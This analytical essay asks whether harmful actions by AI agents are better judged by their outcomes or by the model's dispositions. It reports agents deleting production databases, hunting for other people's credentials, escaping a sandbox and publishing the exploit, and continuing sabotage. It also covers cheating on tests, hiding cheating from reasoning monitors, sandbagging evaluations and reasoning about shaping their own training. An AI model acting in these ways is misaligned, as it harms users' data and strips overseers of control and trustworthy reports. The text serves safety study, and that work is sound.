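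Anthropic describes the Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 cases as attempts to complete the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. It puts the rate for Opus 5 at about the same level as for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk from misalignment remains "low" for the newer Mythos 5.2, but that is an overall judgement, not a frequency.

The rate of under 0.01% is per completion, and an agent may need hundreds of completions to finish one job. If a job takes 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% would mean that up to 2% of jobs include such an action. The real figure could be much lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and several attempts may fall within the same job.

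The completions Anthropic monitored for Fable 5.1 also came from both ordinary internal work and evaluations, so a single percentage doesn't show how often the model misbehaved in each. It also doesn't show how often the model misbehaves for customers, whose systems and safeguards may be quite different. Anthropic warns that the rate of cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview, below one in a million Claude Code transcripts, may be higher in other deployments. These rates also leave out any misbehavior that the automated checks miss.

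Averages like these can also be low even when the rate is high in some rare situations. In one of Anthropic's tests, models were given a task on a computer that showed a login screen, but they weren't given a password. Every production Claude model tested tried to guess or otherwise obtain credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious hacks in about 20% of runs. However, guessing a password in a test is far less serious than deleting a company's data.

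Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in simulated production systems where it was under time pressure, could not ask a human for guidance and had a task that was hard to finish without side effects. It took destructive actions 0.3% of the time, much less often than earlier models. This rate is 30 times the 0.01% ceiling for getting around restrictions in internal use, though the two figures measure different behaviours.

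The percentages also don't measure severity. Anthropic's permission system, auto mode, blocked several of the Fable 5.1 attempts before they had any effect, but these count the same as attempts that succeeded. An honest mistake that destroys a database may not count, because most of the categories concern getting around restrictions.

### Rarer failures that do more damage

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model up to that time by a significant margin, but also as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in more danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places.

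A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad intention or a dangerous misunderstanding. Its methods may also be harder for an ordinary user to follow, which makes casual supervision less effective. Because it usually works well, people also have good reason to give it more access and check on it less often.

The effect on total harm depends on how the changes compare:

expected harm = number of tasks × chance of failure per task × average damage per failure

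Suppose an older model fails in 10 of every million tasks and each failure costs $1,000. The expected cost is $10,000 per million tasks. If a newer model fails only once in a million tasks but each failure costs $100,000, the expected cost is $100,000 per million tasks, ten times as much. If people also give the newer model five times as many tasks, the total expected cost is 50 times as high.

One of Anthropic's incidents shows how greater capability creates new opportunities for harm. In a test, a simulated user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher. The model gained broad internet access and sent the message, as requested. It then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. A weaker model with the same tendency would not have escaped, so it would have had no exploit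 to publish.

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic calls this sort of behaviour reckless, a word it uses loosely for cases where a model appears to ignore common sense or explicit safety constraints. It does not generally intend the word to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic is also "fairly confident" that the worst incidents were attempts to complete assigned tasks by unwanted means, not signs of a hidden goal.

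The evidence that failures became rarer is stronger than the evidence that they became more damaging. Anthropic measured destructive behaviour in several tests, and Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6. Its evidence on damage consists of descriptions of a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model, and it doesn't quantify the damage. Mythos Preview also didn't do better on every test. When outside testers gave the models transcripts in which sabotage of safety research had already begun, the later of two Mythos Preview versions continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6.

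Even so, the case is a good reason not to treat better behaviour in tests as proof of lower risk. Anthropic says that every version of Mythos Preview it used looked safer than Opus 4.6 in assessments that isolated the model's tendencies and decisions, but it still urged outside users not to deploy the model where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm. Similarly, Mythos 5.1's rate of boundary-crossing stayed under 0.01%, but Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

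### How the incidents bear on the two views

The deletions support the outcome-first view mainly as a guide to prevention. Replit could separate its databases without knowing why the agent had deleted one. At PocketOS, a token that worked only for web domains would have stopped the deletion command, and backups stored elsewhere would have limited the damage, whether the agent was confused or reckless.

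These incidents give less support to the argument that one irreversible action can be enough for catastrophe. Both companies got their data back, even though the Replit agent had ruled out a rollback and the PocketOS agent had called deleting a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists break-ins to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, but neither these nor the other incidents were catastrophes at the scale of society. The incidents show that very damaging actions are available to agents and that agents sometimes take them, which is a necessary part of the argument. Whether the worst available action would be catastrophic depends on what people connect agents to next.

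The most useful evidence for the disposition-first view is that similar behaviour recurs across models and settings. The PocketOS agent, running Opus 4.6, went looking for a token when its credentials didn't work. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sometimes searched for credentials when it lacked access to a service, and the login-screen test produced related behaviour in every production model. Purely random slips would be unlikely to keep taking this form. A few cases picked out after the event can suggest a false pattern, but Anthropic also found a plausible cause in the training of Mythos 5.1. Some training environments had accidentally rewarded guessing credentials, and the habit had spread to other environments. After an audit, Anthropic temporarily removed around half of its computer-use environments from future training runs. Tighter permissions at one company would not have fixed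 that cause, although the finding doesn't show what happened at PocketOS.

Harmful actions can share a cause even when they are very rare. In one of thousands of trials run by an outside partner, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in the test setup to read files outside its sandbox. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same evaluation. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, and the partner has fixed the flaw.

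Chance still affects whether a model acts destructively. Anthropic took internal coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, cut each transcript off just before that action, and had the models choose the next action again. They repeated a destructive action less than half the time, though the exact rates depended heavily on which model's transcripts Anthropic used.

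## Why would the cause matter if the harm is the same?

Knowing why an agent deleted a database doesn't help the company that lost the data, but it may help everyone else who runs the same agent. The disposition-first argument is that the cause of a failure affects what happens next. Two failures that did equal damage can differ in how likely they are to recur, how many copies of the model fail at once, whether the harmful behaviour continues over many steps, and how that behaviour responds to retraining.

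### Recurrence

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database while trying to recover from a failed login. The customer restores the data and runs the job again with the login still broken. If the deletion was a rare chance outcome, it almost certainly won't happen again, but if a broken login reliably leads this agent to delete things, the customer will probably lose the data again.

Someone who holds the outcome-first view can accept all of this, because the two cases differ only in P(harm given s). We could estimate that probability by resampling, without a theory of what the model wants or misunderstands.

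Rerunning an agent can test for harm in situations people have already seen, but not in ones nobody has thought of. Knowing the cause of a harmful action helps people decide which other situations to test. An agent that deletes things because it will do almost anything to finish a task may also do damage when it runs out of disk space or when a reviewer is slow to answer, while an agent that misread one unusual error message probably won't.

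This assumes that the tendency belongs to the model and not just to the situations it encounters. One way to check is to give many models the same tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, does this for cheating. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

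In December 2026, the cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. Every model faced the same scenarios, so P(s) was the same for all, and the nearly eighty-fold difference must come from P(harm given s), which depends on the model and the software that runs it.

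How often a model cheats depends partly on the model, but its instructions still have a large effect. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated 33.0% of the time under the ordinary instructions and 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

The gap between models can also be much smaller. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks, and all five cheated. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute still thinks that how much a model cheats depends largely on training techniques, including alignment training, and not on capability alone.

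Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the view that cheating on a test is a warning sign of trouble where the stakes are higher. This is plausible for cases like the deleted build file, where the agent did to a test environment what other agents have done to real ones. But the overall ranking could be a poor guide to rare, irreversible harm, because a model might readily game a scoring program and still be very careful with other people's data.

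User reports are weaker evidence that similar failures keep happening. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. It labels 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, and rates 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the incidents, and a language model classified them. Sorting almost any set of complaints into fourteen categories will produce recurring types, so the categories alone don't show that the causes recur.

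A tendency may also carry over to later models. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. If that is right, a tendency that does little damage now could reappear in a system with much more access. Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 did exploit the same flaw in the same evaluation, although two related models are a small sample.

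### Failures that strike many copies at once

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model, and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful failure each day. On average, one copy fails per day, whether the copies fail independently or all fail together on the one day in 10,000 when a shared trigger occurs.

If the failures are independent, the number of failures in a day closely follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1:

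P(exactly k failures) ≈ e⁻¹ / k!

The chance of no failures is about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. Large numbers of failures are very unlikely because k! grows quickly.

| Copies that fail on the same day | Independent failures | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% | 1 in 10,000 |
| At least 6 | about 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 10,000 |
| At least 7 | about 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
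| At least 10 | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 |

When one failure is enough for catastrophe, independent failures are far more dangerous than a shared trigger with the same average failure rate. Suppose any copy of the model could erase an irreplaceable record. Independent failures would probably destroy it on the first day, while with the shared trigger it would have a 96% chance of surviving the year. This is a strong reply for the outcome-first side, because the systematic cause is the safer one here.

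The shared trigger becomes the more likely cause of harm when about seven or more copies must fail together to cause it. For example, a payment network with spare capacity might keep working after losing six agents but collapse after losing ten. Independent failures would disable ten in a day about once in 9 million days, while the shared trigger would do so about once in 10,000 days.

Even a small share of failures with a common cause greatly increases the risk of mass failure. Suppose 1% of each copy's failures come from a trigger that makes every copy fail at once, and the rest are independent. The chance that ten or more copies fail on the same day is then about 1 in 900,000, compared with about 1 in 9 million if all failures were independent.

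Shared causes are also harder to discover in time. If the copies failed independently, the company would almost certainly see a failure within a week and could start fixing the problem. With the shared trigger, it would probably see no failures for a year, and the first one would involve all 10,000 copies. A good safety record is therefore much less reassuring if nobody knows whether the copies fail independently.

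However, copies that share a disposition fail together only if the trigger reaches many of them at about the same time, as a service outage, a software update or a widely read web page might. If all 10,000 copies misread the same unusual date format but customers use that format on different days, the failures will be spread out. Failures from rare random draws usually stay independent, because each copy samples its own output.

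When agents read one another's work, one agent's failure can cause others to fail. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the previous code of six neighbours. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time.

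The model strongly affected whether the cheating spread. In another of Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat in a team's shared record raised cheating by gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, from 44% to 96%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. One agent's unlikely output can therefore spread widely among copies of one model but not among copies of another. Measuring how often single agents fail would not reveal this difference. In Vaid's first experiment, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

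### Checks that miss the same things

Correlation also weakens safeguards. Suppose two checks each miss a harmful action 1 time in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss it 1 time in 1,000,000. If they tend to miss the same actions, the second check adds much less protection.

Reliability engineers often describe this with the beta-factor model. It splits each check's failures into those that affect only that check and a fraction β that disable both. If p is the probability that one check misses, then

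P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1 in 1,000 and β at one tenth, the shared part is 0.0001 and the independent part is 0.00000081. Both checks therefore miss together about 1 time in 10,000, which is about a hundred times the rate given by simple multiplication. A third check exposed to the same shared cause would hardly help, since the 0.0001 would remain. The company would do better to find a check that fails for different reasons.

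Language models share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On a set of multiple-choice questions that 71 models had answered, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second set, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

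Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more in their errors. But more accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities. The best models from two different companies may therefore be less independent than they seem.

These percentages can't replace β in the formula because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer *once both are wrong*. A safety check has only two answers, so any two checks that miss an action give the same wrong answer. The relevant rate for a pair of checks is how often the second misses an action that the first missed. In the same study, Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they had one model grade others. The grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked an answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. An AI monitor could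 approve an agent's harmful action for the same reason.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, around 20% got none. Some of the repeated rejections may reflect real differences between applicants, but the result shows that applying to 20 firms can improve an applicant's chances very little when the firms' models agree.

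*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found similar overlap in forecasts of future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and the errors of each pair had an average correlation of 0.77. It puts the usual figure among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts leaves

(1 + 2 × 0.77) / 3 ≈ 85%

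of the error variance of a single model. With independent errors, 33% would remain. The three models together are worth only about 1.2 independent forecasters. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and the human figure comes from a different study, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Forecasting and multiple-choice questions are also quite unlike deciding whether to run a destructive command.

Someone who takes the outcome-first view can, in principle, deal with correlation by counting how often the checks fail together, without knowing why they do. But joint failures are much rarer than single ones, so counting them takes far more testing. A company that wants a second check with different weaknesses also needs some idea of what causes the first one's failures.

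### Harm that takes many steps

Chance is a poor explanation for harm that needs many coordinated steps, so such harm can reveal something about its cause. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps, and an agent takes each one by an independent error with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The chance of all five is

(1/1,000)⁵ = 1/10¹⁵

In a billion runs, there would be about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing this happen even once.

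Now suppose the first step still has a probability of 1 in 1,000, but once the agent has taken it, each of the four later steps has a probability of one half. The chance of all five steps is then 1/1,000 × (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16,000. A billion runs would produce about 62,500 such sequences. A long harmful sequence is therefore strong evidence that something carried over from one step to the next.

Several things besides a lasting goal can link an agent's harmful actions. An agent that wrongly labels a live database as a test copy may take many destructive steps because the label stays in its transcript. An obstacle in the environment, such as a login that keeps failing, can repeatedly produce the same kind of behaviour. The assigned task also carries over from step to step, and an agent that is reckless about how it completes the task may do harm at several points. Any of these could make a sequence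 of actions look purposeful, as in the incidents where Claude models broke into real systems.

In Vaid's experiments, agents worked on one programming problem and then got a second with an empty team record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the previous agent's written notes, the rate fell from 70% to 39%. The weights were the same in each case, so a goal stored in them can't explain the drop. Most of the first record's effect on the second problem seems to have come from the conversation.

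In the large networks, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Whether cheating persists seems to depend on fairly specific conditions, and Vaid studied only one kind of task.

The cause of a persistent harmful behavior affects what will stop it. Starting a new conversation removes a false belief that exists only in the transcript, but it won't fix a broken login, which the next agent will also encounter, or remove a tendency trained into the model's weights.

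One outcome-first reply is that people can prevent a five-step harm by blocking any one step, without knowing what drives the agent. This works well if the agent gives up when blocked, but much less well if it keeps trying. Suppose a filter stops 90% of attempts at a dangerous action. A single stray command has a 10% chance of getting through. But if an agent keeps looking for a way around the filter and makes 20 attempts, each with an independent 10% chance of success, it has an 88% chance of getting through at least once.

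### Response to correction

Developers who find a harmful behaviour usually try to train it away. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a scoring process rates the result, and training makes highly rated actions more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. This directly changes only behaviour that appears during training, and how much of the harmful behaviour appears then depends on its cause.

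Random errors are hard to correct one at a time. An error with a one-in-a-million probability has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 training runs. Developers can penalise a particular output after it has caused trouble, but the next rare error may be completely different. Broader changes, such as excluding more low-probability tokens when sampling, may prevent many of these errors without anyone having to identify them.

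A reckless habit should be easier to train away once someone knows what triggers it. Suppose an agent looks for other people's passwords half the time when its own login fails. If developers create 1,000 training runs with a broken login, they will get about 500 examples to penalise, instead of having to wait for examples to turn up by chance.

Training may remove only the visible part of the habit. Vaid describes earlier work in which Baker and colleagues (2025) used a monitor to detect cheating in a model's written reasoning and included its verdict in the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to. Instructions can have a similar effect. As the warnings in Kouremetis's tests became stricter, the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure. Warnings increased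 cheating in four models.

A protected goal is one that a model tries to stop training from changing. Suppose a model has a harmful protected goal and would act on it half the time, but only when it believes it is not in training. If it recognises training 99% of the time, it will fail to recognise about ten of 1,000 training runs and act harmfully in about five of them. Penalising those five acts might weaken the goal, or it might make the model better at recognising training. Developers would see the same drop in harmful acts during training either way.

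The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* makes a detailed case for worrying about this. A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, is a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Carlsmith contrasts it with a reward-seeker, which cares only about its reward in the current episode. Both may behave perfectly while people are watching. But if developers set up a test that gives more reward for misbehaving, the reward-seeker will probably reveal itself, while a schemer has a reason to pass up the reward if it suspects a test. A schemer may also underperform on purpose or undermine research meant to make later models safe.

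Intent matters in this account because it determines what we can conclude from good behaviour. Passing a thousand tests is good evidence that a model isn't habitually reckless in the situations tested, but a schemer would pass them too. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers used standard methods to train goal-directed models capable of it. He also takes seriously the possibility that scheming doesn't work, since training might change a model's goals even while it plays along.

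More recent evidence concerns one of the abilities a schemer would need. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models. For example, it considered that a misaligned action might be reinforced, making similar actions more likely, and it took this into account in deciding what to do. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, noticed this reasoning while reading transcripts. Apollo hadn't tried to produce it, and the test environments didn't mention training or future models.

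In Apollo's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. This is hardly scheming, and a developer might even welcome it. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training was over. In their post, Højmark and Newman say their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning, so they want researchers to look for it throughout training and not just in the finished model.

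OpenAI describes similar reasoning in one of its internal models. During reinforcement learning, the model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and sometimes considered the effect but went ahead anyway. In other cases it asked for an output to be excluded from training or given a negative reward. The pattern is not limited to one developer, but this doesn't show that either model succeeded in steering its own training.

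A model may also be wrong about what training rewards. In its work on metagaming (reasoning about how a task is graded or tested), OpenAI notes that a model can correctly recognise an alignment test but misjudge which answer the test rewards. For instance, it might decide that the test rewards following every instruction when the intended behaviour is to refuse dangerous ones. A model with good intentions could then reinforce the behaviour its developers were trying to remove.

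Such reasoning also makes it harder to tell whether a correction has worked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an earlier and a later stage of a model's reinforcement learning. Metagaming increased, while most of the visible signs of reward-seeking stayed roughly flat. According to the paper, the most plausible explanation is that reward-seeking also increased, but metagaming distorted the signs. Developers who looked only at those signs would have concluded that reward-seeking had not changed.

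There is some direct evidence of models acting strategically to avoid correction. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed during evaluations to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. But the goals testers wrote into its instructions strongly influenced how much it deceived them. The result shows what the model could do to pursue a goal, but is weaker evidence that it had such a goal of its own.

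People who put outcomes first object that retraining can't undo a catastrophe. This limits the argument that knowing the cause helps developers correct the model to failures that give some warning, through tests, near misses or smaller accidents. Developers can learn from these failures before a model gets access to anything irreplaceable.

The cause matters even to someone who cares only about the probability of harm, because it affects whether test results predict behaviour in use. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million test runs. If the cause is random error, the rate in use should be similar, provided the tests resemble the real work. If the model is protecting a goal by behaving well when it recognises a test, the rate in use could be one in a hundred. More tests of the same kind would then give a more precise estimate of the rate in tests, but not a better estimate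 of the rate in use.

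## Are the failures of capable models mostly random or systematic?

Knowing a model's disposition helps to predict its next harmful action only if its failures have stable causes, so the disposition-first view is weaker if capable models fail mostly at random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether failures are mostly systematic or random. They ask whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions don't serve any goal.

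### Bias, variance and incoherence

Suppose a model attempts the same task many times. Bias is the distance between its average result and the correct one, and variance is how much the individual results scatter around that average. With squared errors, the two add up exactly:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

Incoherence = Variance / Error

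At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time. At 1, its results scatter around the correct answer without leaning in any direction.

For example, if an agent's code passes a software test with probability q, its error is the failure rate, 1 − q. Bias² is (1 − q)² and variance is q(1 − q), which add up to 1 − q.

Now suppose two agents face the same ten tests. One agent always fails the same test and always passes the other nine. The other agent fails every test 10% of the time. Averaged over the ten tests, the results are:

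| | Fails one test every time | Fails every test 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bias² | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Incoherence | 0% | 90% |

For pass-or-fail tests that count equally, incoherence is the chance that the agent would pass if we picked one of its failures at random and reran that test.

### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and SWE-bench Verified (500 software problems that an agent has to fix). They also gave the models safety questionnaires, with questions such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objective.

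Each model attempted every question or problem at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the attempts used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, with three samples per set, so the variance includes the effects of both changing the prompt and sampling. The main results for these questions use KL divergence instead of squared error, but *The Hot Mess of AI* reports the same pattern with both.

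The most consistent result is that, on every task, the frontier models' failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, since models reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues split each model's attempts at the *same* question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but incoherence was much higher in the longer one. Splitting the SWE-bench attempts by number of actions gave a similar result.

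Longer reasoning may not be the cause of the incoherence, though. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budget, a setting that makes them reason for longer, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Incoherence increased greatly when a model happened to reason for longer than usual for that question.

The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long one Qwen3 model reasoned about them and compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models made fewer errors. Their errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest questions, because bias on those questions fell faster than variance as models got larger. Google's Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't become more incoherent with size on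 the hardest questions.

The researchers also trained small networks from scratch to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and were trained on 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. Each network then ran on its own for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, and bias shrank much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

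However, the software in this experiment always picked the most probable token, so the variance came from the different starting points, not from sampling. An error that a network repeats every time it starts from the same place can therefore count as variance here, even though it would be systematic in the sense that matters for a rare situation.

### Why averaging can't undo an action

Averaging several attempts should cancel out many errors if they are random. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same.

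For example, suppose a model's bias² is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09. Averaging nine answers reduces the variance to 0.01, so the total error falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and incoherence falls from 90% to 50%. Averaging would not reduce the error if all of it were bias.

Averaging works for exam questions because answering a question doesn't change it, so every attempt starts from the same place. But if an agent deletes a database, later attempts start without the data, and averaging can't restore it, even if the other 31 of 32 attempts would have left it alone. Running all 32 in the live system would increase the danger. If each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting the data, the chance that at least one does is about 3%.

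An agent can generate several proposed actions and choose among them by majority vote before running any. This screens out most harmful proposals that occur rarely and at random, but it makes harm slightly more likely in the rare situations where most proposals are harmful. If each of three independent proposals has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance that at least two are harmful is about 3 in a million. If each has a 90% chance, the vote picks a harmful action 97% of the time.

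Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, found many questions of this second kind. They sampled 20 answers per question and looked at the questions on which the majority was wrong. The wrong answers tended to cluster on a single option, and on many questions they were all the same. The clustering was stronger in larger models and in models built for reasoning.

They give a formula for when more votes help. Let p be the chance of a correct answer and κ the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. The margin in favour of the truth is

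Δ = p − κ(1 − p)

Suppose p is 40%. If half of the wrong answers agree, Δ is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, and with enough votes the correct answer will almost certainly win. If 90% of them agree, Δ is 0.40 − 0.54 = −0.14, and extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

More reasoning didn't reliably remove these mistakes either. Shen and Yao asked Qwen3-8B for an immediate answer, then had it reason through the same question. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model gave the same wrong answer after reasoning 26% of the time on one benchmark and 62% on another.

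This finding and the seemingly opposite hot mess result can both be true of the same model, because the two studies measure different things. Choosing questions on which the majority is wrong favours consistent errors. The clustering measure also ignores correct answers. Suppose a model answers correctly in 45% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the other 55%. Its wrong answers are perfectly clustered, yet 45% of its squared error counts as variance.

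### The industrial accident prediction

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal the system was not trained to pursue. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry, and there is a meltdown".

They give two general reasons to expect this. First, small errors add up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them. Second, a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step according to fixed rules. Only a vanishingly small fraction of such systems consistently pursue a fixed goal.

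RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, replies that the second reason proves too much, because systems that write grammatical English are also a vanishingly small fraction of all dynamical systems, and training finds them anyway. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, accepts this and says that is the point, since developers have to work hard for nearly every useful property. That seems right, but developers are already working hard to make models pursue long tasks reliably. The important question is whether they will achieve this before or after they get the goals right, and counting dynamical systems can't answer it.

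The prediction also has an important exception for badly specified objectives. The paper splits bias into two parts: the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues think the second gap was negligible in their tasks, where the correct answers were clear. But when developers specify an objective badly, they expect this gap to dominate as models improve, because it doesn't shrink as the other errors do. They therefore want relatively more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model scores well in ways its developers didn't intend.

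This exception covers some of the most worrying behaviour of deployed agents. For example, training accidentally rewarded Claude Mythos 5.1 for guessing credentials. This happened because the training objective differed from what its developers intended, so the hot mess experiments give no reason to expect such failures to become rarer or more random.

### Wrong answers and harmful actions

Most of the evidence comes from exam questions and coding tests. A wrong answer to a chemistry question is not a misaligned action; the model usually just doesn't know the answer. RobertM similarly objects that the small networks in the experiment missed the lowest point because they *couldn't* follow the path, so we learn very little from them about what a more capable system would be inclined to do.

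Sohl-Dickstein finds this distinction confusing, because a propensity is a tendency to behave in some way and a lack of ability can cause one. That definition is fine, but it covers tendencies whose causes respond differently to progress. Making a model more capable should remove errors that come from a lack of skill, but it may leave a harmful inclination in place or give it more scope.

The safety questionnaires are closer to the subject, but they also have problems. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers across samples, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable in the data. They also show detailed multiple-choice results only for question sets with noticeable trends. What a model writes about disconnection is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with access to the relevant systems.

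*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation for the result about reasoning length. A short chain of plausible reasoning may support fewer of the available answers than a long one. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the questions themselves, whatever model was answering, and the correlation would be weak evidence about how models work. Comparing attempts at the same question, as Hägele and colleagues did, doesn't rule this out.

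Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects to basing regulation on the results. The method requires a known correct answer, which is often missing in real work. Kinne worries about systems that stay consistent and pass every standard check while their outputs drift from reality in one direction. Kinne founded VeracIQ, a method for detecting such drift, and so has an interest in the question. In principle, this drift is bias, and the formula would register it if someone kept comparing the outputs with the truth instead of relying on a benchmark score from before deployment.

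### Random outcomes with a stable cause

A more basic difficulty is that an outcome can vary from run to run and still come from a disposition. In Anthropic's login-screen test, for example, Mythos 5.1 escalated from seeking credentials to more serious hacks in about 20% of runs. For that 20%, the formula for pass-or-fail tests gives a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, so incoherence is 80%.

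The more serious hacks don't seem to be mostly random accidents. A model that hacks this way in a fifth of its runs has a tendency worth worrying about, which philosophers would call a chancy disposition, and we can use that tendency to predict fairly well what a thousand copies would do in the same situation.

Variance also combines failures that need different remedies. An agent may lose track of an early instruction during a long task, skip a check that it makes in most other runs, or vary in which of two conflicting rules it follows. All of these raise the variance, but a reminder just before the risky step might fix the lost instruction and do nothing about the conflicting rules.

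Variation can even be deliberate. A good poker player doesn't always bluff with the same hand, because opponents would learn the pattern and exploit it. An AI system that varied its behaviour for strategic reasons would look incoherent by this measure.

### Shares and absolute amounts

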